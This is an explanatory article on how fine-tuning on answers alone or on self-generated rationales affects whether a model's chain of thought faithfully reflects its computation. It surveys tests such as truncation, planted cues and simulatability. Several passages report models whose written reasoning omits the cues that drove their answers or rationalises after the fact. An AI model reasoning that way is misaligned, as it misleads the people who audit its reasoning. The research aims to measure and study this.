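# How Fine-Tuning on Final Answers or on Self-Generated Rationales Affects the Faithfulness of a Model's Reasoning

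## Two ways to fine-tune a model on questions with known answers

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a fairly small set of examples, after its long initial training on general text. When the examples are questions with known answers, a developer can build the training set with little work in two ways. In answer-only fine-tuning, each question is paired with only its correct answer. In training on self-generated rationales, the model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developer trains it on the attempts that ended in the correct answer. Both methods can raise the share of questions that the model gets right. Their effect on the model's written reasoning is a separate question, and it matters to anyone who reads that reasoning to find out why the model answered as it did.

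Many people read a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers that work with written model reasoning and counted 217 whose method or safety argument depends on that reading. They argue that nobody should rely on the reasoning in this way without a separate check.

### From next-token prediction to written reasoning

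A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. During training the text already exists, so the software can compare each prediction with the token that followed. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss.

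After this process, a model tends to continue text rather than answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, such a model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same loss to prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The training code also masks the prompt's tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users type. The masked tokens still serve as context for every prediction that follows. Sebastian Raschka explains the reason for masking with an example of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, where a loss over the whole sequence would have about 95% of its terms on the prompt.

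Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) recount in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is often enough to produce it. Answers to multi-step problems tend to improve when a model writes this text. One reason to expect this is that a model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, however hard the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that written steps get around this limit, because the model can write down a partial result and use it in its next prediction. The text can therefore contribute to the answer, but it may not do so in a given case.

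### One word problem, two training rows

The following problem is adapted from one that Lobo and colleagues use. Ana has 5 cards and Ben has 3 fewer. How many do they have together? We write x for the question, y for the correct answer (7), and r for a rationale, meaning written reasoning offered in support of the answer.

For answer-only fine-tuning the row is the question followed by "7", and training minimises

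−log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the answer immediately after the question, with nothing in between.

For the other method the developer has to sample first. One attempt might run "Ben has 3 cards, and 5 + 3 = 8". The answer is wrong, so the attempt goes in the bin. Another runs "Ben has 5 − 3 = 2 cards. Together they have 5 + 2 = 7", and that one becomes training data. The rule that sorts them is the correctness filter, and it looks only at the final answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a repeating training loop around this filter, on the stated assumption that rationales which lead to correct answers are better than rationales which do not. The quantity to minimise is now

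−log p(r, y | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

| Part of the row | Text | Answer-only fine-tuning | Training on a self-generated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (x) | Ana has 5 cards and Ben has 3 fewer. How many do they have together? | Context only, no training signal | Context only, no training signal |
| Rationale (r) | Ben has 5 − 3 = 2 cards. Together they have 5 + 2 = 7. | Absent | Training signal on every token |
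| Answer (y) | 7 | Training signal | Training signal |

If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, 18 of the 19 tokens that contribute to the loss in the longer row belong to the rationale. The rationale's share of the loss itself is probably even larger. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.2 straight after the question, for a loss of 1.6. After a rationale that ends in "= 7", the model only has to copy the number, so the probability might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from p(r | x), which trains the model to reproduce a particular text. The answer term rewards the model for writing 7 after that text, whether it gets the 7 from the subtraction and the addition, from the last line alone, or directly from the question. Neither term compares the rationale with the computation inside the model.

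Answer-only fine-tuning leaves the rationale r out of the loss, but it can still affect the model's reasoning. The same parameters produce both the bare answer and the chain of thought that a user may later request, so an update that improves the answers can disrupt the chain of thought.

The source of the rationale matters too. Rationales can be written by people, by a teacher model that is usually stronger, or by the model being trained. Only the last kind is self-generated, meaning text the model could already produce unaided. Labels in the literature need care. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write reasoning for a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, and kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers, so filtering for correctness doesn't show that rationales are self-generated. Lobo and colleagues meant to study fine-tuning without reasoning steps, but on GSM8K,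 a dataset of school word problems, they could not raise accuracy with question-and-answer pairs, so they used the dataset's worked solutions instead.

The order of the rationale and the answer also matters. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such training, describes methods that place the answer before the rationale as well as the more common reverse. A model that writes the answer first cannot use the written steps to reach it. Putting the rationale first allows the answer to depend on the steps but does not guarantee that it will.

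### Accurate, valid, plausible, faithful

Accuracy is the share of final answers that match the answer key. A model can have it with no reasoning on the page.

Nwadike and colleagues count reasoning as valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Anyone can check this for Ana and Ben without knowing anything about the model. A right answer is poor evidence of valid reasoning on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for invalid reasoning with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

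Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a human reader. Zelikman and colleagues measured something close to plausibility by asking 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank a rationale from the STaR-trained model above one from the same model before training. They also preferred the trained model's rationales to human-written ones, possibly because some of the human-written ones were poor. One version of the dataset they came from contains the explanation "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times.

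The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which says that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They were writing about explanation methods such as heat maps over the input words, but researchers have since applied the definition to chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction, which may be worse than seeing no explanation.

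They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation in words approximates the computation and loses something, so a search for counterexamples will always succeed. Users need to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for their purpose. Barez and colleagues, who are strict about most things, agree that a chain of thought need only report the internal operations that mattered causally.

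Lee and Hockenmaier warn that many papers use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is much closer to validity.

### Reliance and disclosure

Even in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, faithfulness covers two properties that researchers test separately. Reliance means that the answer depends causally on the written steps, so altering a step that ought to matter will alter the answer. If the answer would stay the same whatever the steps were, the chain "is a narrative rather than a record" (Xin, 2026, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*). Disclosure means that the reasoning mentions the factors that drove the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness only as disclosure, in terms of the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that were. On a social-bias task, Matton found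 explanations that hid the bias's influence.

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning doesn't disclose what influenced it. Barez and colleagues imagine asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, where the third side is 13 cm and the correct answer is 30 cm, but adding the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the prompt. The model may work through Pythagoras correctly, then copy "32" into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the planted sum. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of the answer to depend on the reasoning. That seems debatable, because the answer may well have followed from the last written step. If so, the failure is that the model didn't disclose where that step came from. A model can also disclose an influence in a sentence that has no effect on its answer. For example, it might write "the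 prompt gives the total as 32" and answer 32, when it would have answered 32 whatever it wrote.

### Three rationales that end in 7

The problem about Ana and Ben's cards shows how these notions differ. Suppose the model writes, "Ben has 3 cards. Together they have 5 + 3 = 7." The answer is right and both steps are wrong, but this doesn't settle whether the text is faithful. The model may have made two errors that cancelled out, in which case the text accurately records its calculation. Or it may have reached 7 in a way it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues describe a case that suggests unwritten reasoning. A model gives a triangle's third side as 16, later uses 13 with no written step to account for it, and ends with the correct perimeter.

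Now suppose the model has encountered the problem before, and its answer is fixed at 7 before it writes anything. It then produces the textbook derivation, 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 + 2 = 7. The reasoning is valid and plausible, but the model did not use it to reach the answer. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained by their method could do this, and that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to rule out. Barez and colleagues describe a related mismatch in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59 internally and found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying digits, which was an incomplete account of its computation.

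Finally, suppose the model writes, "Puzzles like this usually come out at 7, so the answer is 7." If that habit did produce the answer, the rationale is faithful, though it is also invalid and would persuade nobody. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that reasoning can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. A rationale like this is more useful to someone auditing the model than the tidy derivation.

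The correctness filter passes every one of these rationales, because they all end in 7. The filter relies only on correct answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using to evaluate faithfulness, arguing that a faithful method must explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Accuracy also does not seem to bring faithfulness automatically. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured both on mathematical and multi-hop questions and found only weak or inconsistent associations between them.

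Difficulty might tie a model's answer to its written reasoning. Xin gave models a puzzle that required tracking four letters through a series of swaps between boxes. With four or more swaps, no capable model of up to 14 billion parameters beat chance without writing the steps down, so a model that reliably solves that puzzle is very likely using what it wrote. The question about Ana and Ben's cards doesn't require written steps, and a training set may hold many questions like it. For those, it is unclear what would keep the reasoning tied to the answer if training checks only the answer.

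## How the faithfulness of reasoning is measured

Nobody can yet trace the full computation behind a model's answer, so researchers test the faithfulness of its chain of thought indirectly. To test reliance, they edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To test disclosure, they add something to the question that might sway the model and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They also measure simulatability, which is how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

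All of these tests can mislead, especially after fine-tuning, which can alter a model's accuracy, its output format and how consistently it answers. Any of these can change a faithfulness score even if the link between reasoning and answer stays the same.

### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

Many tests of whether a model relies on its chain of thought go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and treated each sentence as a step, which gave an average of four steps per chain.

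The simplest intervention is to truncate the chain, first to nothing and then after each sentence in turn, and ask for an answer immediately. If the model gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably made no difference. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was settled. To score a task, they plot how often the truncated chain leads to the same answer as the full chain against the fraction of the chain kept, and take the area above the curve. The score is 0 if truncation never changes the answer, and it rises as answers depend on more of the chain.

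The same model scored 0.44 on AQuA (algebra word problems) and 0.02 on ARC Easy (school science questions). Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on ARC Easy. Reliance on reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a single figure for a model means little.

In the inserted-mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. One AQuA question states that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on the altered sentence. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as they did under truncation. The test can understate how much a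 model relies on its reasoning, because the answer may stay the same if the rewrite fails to introduce a plausible mistake or if the model notices the error and corrects it. The rewriting model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues used filler text to test whether the model benefits only from the extra computation a longer text allows, regardless of its content. They replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. Accuracy was no higher than when the model answered immediately, and on some tasks it was slightly lower, perhaps because the model had rarely encountered such text in training. This suggests that length alone did not help, but it doesn't rule out hidden computation while the model writes meaningful words.

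A paraphrase test checked whether the wording carries information that human readers would miss, such as in punctuation or word choice. A model that could not see the question reworded the opening of each chain of thought. The original model then completed the chain, and accuracy barely changed. An unchanged answer counts in favour of faithfulness in this test, but against it in truncation.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. In the problem about Ana and Ben's cards, a model could work out 5 − 3 and 5 + 2 internally, get 7, and then write down the same two sums. Cutting the text would not change the answer, even though the text describes the computation correctly. A test can also make unfaithful reasoning look faithful, so Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

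### Scoring a single question

The area score describes a whole task. Lobo and colleagues adapted the tests to score each question separately. They cut an N-step chain after each step and find the earliest step i at which the model gives the same answer as with the full chain. They then count the fraction i/N of the chain as faithful. If a five-step chain first yields its final answer after step 2, two fifths of it counts as faithful. Their filler version replaces the missing steps with dots. Their paraphrase version uses another model to reword only the last steps of the chain.

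The fraction is easy to understand but rather crude. The shortest version contains one step, so a model that could answer from the question alone would still score one fifth on a five-step chain and one half on a two-step chain. A fine-tuned model that writes shorter chains could therefore score higher without relying on them any more than before. Lucky matches also lower the score, since a random guess after the first step of a four-option question agrees with the final answer a quarter of the time. To limit the number of runs when comparing models, Lobo and colleagues truncated at only 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and reported how often the answer matched.

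Comparing answers also misses any effect too small to change the answer. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the change in the answer's probability instead. They replace one step with an irrelevant fact from the same domain, let the model write the rest of the chain again, and calculate

log p(a | x, r) − log p(a | x, r′)

Here x is the question, r the rationale, r′ the altered rationale, and a the model's original answer, which may be wrong. The logarithms are natural, so e raised to the score is the ratio of the two probabilities. The baseline version of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.58 on GSM8K. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, replacing a step divided the probability of the original answer by about 1.8 on average. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 would be a change of that size. The model would still probably give the same answer, so a test that compared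 only answers would usually record no effect.

The result depends heavily on the kind of edit. With the same model and dataset, Swaroop and colleagues got an average of 0.43, or a factor of 1.5, when they replaced a step but left all the later steps unchanged. When they deleted the step and everything after it, the average was 3.47, or a factor of 32. Deletion usually removes the line that contains the result, so much of the factor of 32 may come from removing a number the model could copy. Scores from different edits are not comparable, even though they are all called faithfulness.

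Extreme scores also need careful interpretation. When Swaroop and colleagues selected training data, they discarded altered chains that scored above 8, a factor of about 3,000. Those chains had typically become incoherent, which makes any particular answer unlikely. They also discarded chains that scored below 0.5, in which the model had typically ignored the replaced step or corrected itself.

### When the model can answer without the steps

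A low reliance score may only mean that the question was easy. Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of between 2 and 16 numbers and counted how often the answer was the same with and without a chain of thought. The answers matched more often on easier sums and for larger models. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues concluded that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

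Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models and questioned that conclusion. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks unfaithful. They corrected for this by dividing the agreement rate by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). They argue that if the score measured unfaithfulness, capable models would have to reason differently from people on every task they do well.

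R² rose from only 0.025 to 0.74 after the correction, but part of that increase may come from the correction itself. A model that always picks A gives the same letter every time the options are shuffled, so Bentham and colleagues divide its score by 1. A model that reliably finds the right one of four options gives the same letter only when the shuffle leaves that option in place, about a quarter of the time, so they divide its score by about a quarter, which multiplies it by about four. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models more than those of models that always pick the same letter.

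Even so, some link to accuracy is unavoidable. Lanham and colleagues' large model was 96% accurate on ARC Easy both with and without reasoning, so its two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions, however much the model relied on its reasoning.

This complicates comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. If training teaches a model to answer directly a question it used to solve in steps, its reliance score on that question will fall, even though its reasoning may be unchanged on questions that are still hard for it. A fairer comparison would use questions that the model needs written steps to answer both before and after training. Xin's box-swap puzzle was built to meet this condition.

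A model's reliance on its reasoning is also distinct from the accuracy that reasoning adds. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, reasoning raised the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' model by only one point. Yet the truncation score was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks, so the reasoning was changing answers without making many more of them correct.

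### When the model copies the last line

Many chains of thought end with a sentence such as "The answer is 7". A test that alters this sentence may measure little more than whether the model copies it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examined this using reference solutions from GSM8K and Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Corrupting the final third of a solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did no damage. When Garcia removed only the sentence stating the answer, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76. This suggests that the larger drop came mostly from the altered answer sentence, rather than from disrupting important computation near the end.

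Garcia then left the reasoning correct and changed only the closing statement. For Ana and Ben, such a chain would read, "Ben has 5 − 3 = 2 cards. Together they have 5 + 2 = 7. The answer is 8." The model gave the wrong answer from the closing statement on 63% of the prepared chains and 69% of the chains it had generated itself, so unfamiliar text was not the cause. When the steps were wrong but the last line was correct, the model still gave the right answer 95% of the time.

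Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. With a plain closing line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. A stronger closing statement raised the 7B model's rate to 100%. Position mattered more than wording, and when Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header above the question, the 7B model followed it only 2% of the time.

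Editing a finished chain tests only how the model reads it, so it can miss the model's reliance on its steps while writing. Garcia also stopped the 3B model partway through its own reasoning and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for the complete chain. As it wrote, the model was getting closer to an answer it did not have at the start, but when it later read a finished chain, it took the answer from the last line.

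The older tests have the same problem. In Lanham and colleagues' examples, the chain ends by naming the chosen option. They decided against paraphrasing entire chains because the last steps almost always contain the answer, which the model would then repeat. Fine-tuning can add to the problem if every training rationale ends with an answer line in a fixed format, because the model then practices copying from that line, and this alone may change its scores.

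Garcia recommends that researchers who corrupt a model's reasoning confirm that the model does much better with the chain than with the question alone, record where the chain states its answer, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Repeating the test without the answer line shows how much of the effect came from copying the stated answer. But changing that line can introduce new errors. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini, another small model, put a minus sign in front of 58 of its 100 answers.

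### Planting a cue and looking for a mention

The usual test of disclosure goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inserting a biased hint into the question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when its answer changes. The model answers each question with and without the hint. The experimenter then counts how many of the chains whose answer switched to the hinted option mention the hint.

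The hint can be a simple mark beside an answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) began the prompt with a few easy questions that had a black square beside each correct option. They then put a black square beside one option of the real question, which could be wrong. If a model switches to the marked option, its reasoning should acknowledge that it used the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square only 3% of the time, the highest rate among models not trained to reason at length. Reasoning models mentioned it more often.

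Counting only switched answers excludes those that would have matched the hint anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that, on 100 questions with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer in 58, had already given that answer without the hint in 37, and gave a different answer in 5. Without the restriction, 37 of the 95 matching answers would count as failures to mention a hint that may have had no effect. But the restriction also excludes cases where the hint changed how the model reached its answer without changing the answer itself. In many of those 37 cases, the hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the outcome.

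A model can also switch answers by chance, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a score that accounts for cued answers that the cue did not cause.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count false claims that a cue influenced the answer as well as failures to mention its influence. Counting mentions alone would give a high score to a model that always said the cue had influenced it. One of their cues is a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. Hase and Potts multiply the share of influenced answers that the second model correctly identifies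 as influenced by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced, then take the square root. If these shares are 50% and 98%, the score is 0.7. If the reasoning always says that the cue influenced the answer, the second model identifies no answers as uninfluenced and the score is 0. They also run the second model on the answer alone, to measure how much the reasoning improves its predictions.

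Deciding what counts as a mention takes judgement. Lewis-Lim et al. gave models medical questions with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong option. Some chains referred to this sentence only as support for a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A search for the word "colleagues" would count that as disclosure. But a reader would think the opinion confirmed a conclusion the model had reached by itself, when the opinion had actually changed the answer.

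*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection to treating an omitted cue as proof of unfaithfulness. It argues that a chain of thought is a compressed report, so it can leave out the cue and still describe reasoning that the model used. Conversely, a chain can mention a cue that did not drive the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. The hint might make the model a little more likely to bring up evidence for one option, and the answer could then follow from that evidence. In that case, the reasoning would pass a test of whether the answer relies on it, but fail this one because it doesn't mention the hint.

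That defence seems right about reliance. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a user's opinion swayed a medical answer, because the auditor needs the missing sentence.

The planted-cue test also covers only the influence that the experimenter planted, and it works only while models respond to such cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models respond to them less and less, which leaves few changed answers to study. Fine-tuning can have the same effect. If a model resists more cues after fine-tuning, how often it mentions the cue is measured on different questions before and after, and any difference may partly reflect the change in questions.

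### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should also be informative about cases it doesn't mention. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, changing the age should affect the diagnosis. Simulatability tests check this by having an observer read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predict the model's answer to an altered question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires a good explanation to be general, meaning it reveals how the model treats other inputs, and precise, meaning the predictions it leads to are correct. The observer may also decide that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction.

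Observers can often guess a model's answer without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer, which is another language model, predict once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error and scores 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the observer less accurate. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about people's health, jobs and finances, and found scores between 11% and 37%. They mainly studied explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusion about chains of thought.

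The choice of altered questions matters because an explanation may not help an observer predict the model's answer to some of them. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model's explanation states that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the observer must predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the model's information about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. They avoided such cases by pairing real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and blood pressure.

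This kind of test can reveal problems that researchers did not deliberately introduce. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

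The observer is usually a language model because this is cheap, but the goal is to help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the comparison with both human users and model judges. They treat simulatability mainly as a measure of how useful an explanation is, which is a more modest claim than faithfulness. This caution seems justified, because an accurate explanation written after the decision would score just as well as one the model used to reach it.

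An explanation can score well even when it comes from a different model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take the gap as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. The gap appeared in all five families tested, but it is small, so most of the score seems to come from information any competent model could have supplied.

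Inconsistent answers also lower simulatability. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time on average. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this effect when they trained three models to reason in fewer tokens. Simulatability fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Across all 15, the change in simulatability correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in reasoning length (0.46).

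The clearest example involves Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, predicting diabetes from patient records. Before training to a target length, it predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor. Afterward, it predicted diabetes for about half of prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Consistency dropped from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the simulatability score dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. The reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

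It is debatable whether such a fall should count as lost faithfulness. The answers may have become noisier while the chain describes each one as well as before. But a chain that presents glucose as decisive overstates its role if the same glucose level leads to both answers. Researchers can at least separate the effect of noisier answers from that of worse explanations by asking the model each question many times and calculating the score of an ideal observer who always predicts its most common answer. Using this method, Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. Gemma's answers were more consistent, so its explanations left more of its predictable behaviour unexplained.

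Averages can also hide the cases of most interest, those in which the altered question changes the model's answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 points less accurate in these cases, even for the models the researchers had not yet trained. For example, Olmo3-7B answered "no" for a patient with a low genetic risk of diabetes and dismissed genetic risk as secondary to glucose, but it answered "yes" for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk. All three observers had believed the reasoning and were wrong.

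### Checking the tests against human labels

One way to compare the tests is to check their scores against human judgements. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did this with FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark of chains of thought that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. They measured how often a test rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more likely to be unfaithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built score they examined. Only a language model prompted to act as a judge did better, at 0.782.

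The main reason is that 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues could not show that any of the purpose-built scores did better than chance among chains with wrong answers. Among those with correct answers, these scores reached 0.63 to 0.67, and the judge reached 0.83. The tests should therefore give some information about the rationales that pass a correctness filter as a group, but not much about any single one.

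The labels may be unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and someone who finds a mistake in a chain may call it unfaithful when it is only invalid. That would help explain why the labels cluster on wrong answers. Poor agreement between the tests and the labels could come from problems with the tests, the labels or both.

There is no agreed standard for checking faithfulness scores, so a score is best read as the result of one particular intervention. An improvement on one test may not carry over to another.

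| Test | What it detects | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation and inserted mistakes | Whether the answer changes when the written steps change | Easy questions look like ignored reasoning, and copying the last line looks like use of the steps |
| Filler text | Whether extra length alone improves answers | Hidden computation during meaningful text |
| Paraphrase | Whether exact wording carries hidden information | Whether the answer needed the steps at all |
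| Drop in log-probability | Effects too small to change the answer | The size depends on the type of edit, and incoherent text inflates it |
| Planted cue | Whether the reasoning mentions a known influence | Influences that nobody planted, and reliance on the written steps |
| Simulatability | Whether the reasoning helps predict related answers | Whether the model used the reasoning; inconsistent answers lower the score |

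## What training on answers alone does to a model's reasoning

In theory, fine-tuning a model on answers alone should make its later rationales less faithful. The training examples contain no reasoning, so the loss does nothing to maintain or improve the model's reasoning. The model does get better at answering without writing anything first. If a user then asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model may already have its answer before it writes the steps, and the steps may play no part in producing it.

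The evidence only partly supports each step of this argument, and the argument describes just one way reasoning can go wrong. After answer-only training, a model may write no reasoning, write worse reasoning, or write good reasoning that its answer doesn't depend on. Researchers who rely on a single score can easily mistake one of these for another.

### No training signal for the reasoning

Although the loss contains no rationale, practice at answering can still change a model's chain of thought, for better or worse.

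In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this side effect in a model that answers questions about images. They trained one version on 193,000 short answers from nine datasets, and a baseline on a few hundred examples that taught only the output format. Across eight benchmarks, the version trained on answers was 5.6 points more accurate than the baseline when it answered without reasoning (71.1% against 65.5%) and 2.9 points more accurate when it reasoned first (65.6% against 62.7%). About half of the gain carried over to the chain of thought. The largest gains were on science questions, where the model may have learned facts that help with or without reasoning.

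Training on short answers did little to improve chain-of-thought accuracy on the two benchmarks that need calculation. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the baseline's on ChartQA (questions about charts) and 1.7 points lower on MathVista (visual maths problems). On MathVista, the baseline did slightly better with reasoning than without it (40.3% against 39.3%), while the model trained on answers did clearly worse with reasoning (38.6% against 43.2%). When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on rationales written by GPT-4o instead of short answers, its average chain-of-thought accuracy was 10.5 points above the baseline's. This suggests that the reasoning missing from short answers matters, at least for accuracy.

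A similar gap appears between classifying a text and explaining the classification. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies rationales that are lists of important words from the input, not chains of thought. In one example, a model must decide how "There are ten children playing" relates to a sentence about five children playing soccer. The answer is contradiction, and the human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the important words. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to classify such pairs, check factual claims and identify medical occupations from biographies.

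Accuracy rose sharply on the first two tasks, where the models had started near chance, but the words the models named when asked did not move consistently towards the human choices. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap with the human-marked words fell from 43 to 30 out of 100 on the sentence pairs and rose from 29 to 33 on the factual claims. Fayyaz and colleagues also used gradients to estimate which words the predicted label was most sensitive to. On both tasks, these words moved closer to the human choices in all three models, so training had changed what the models responded to without a matching change in the words they named.

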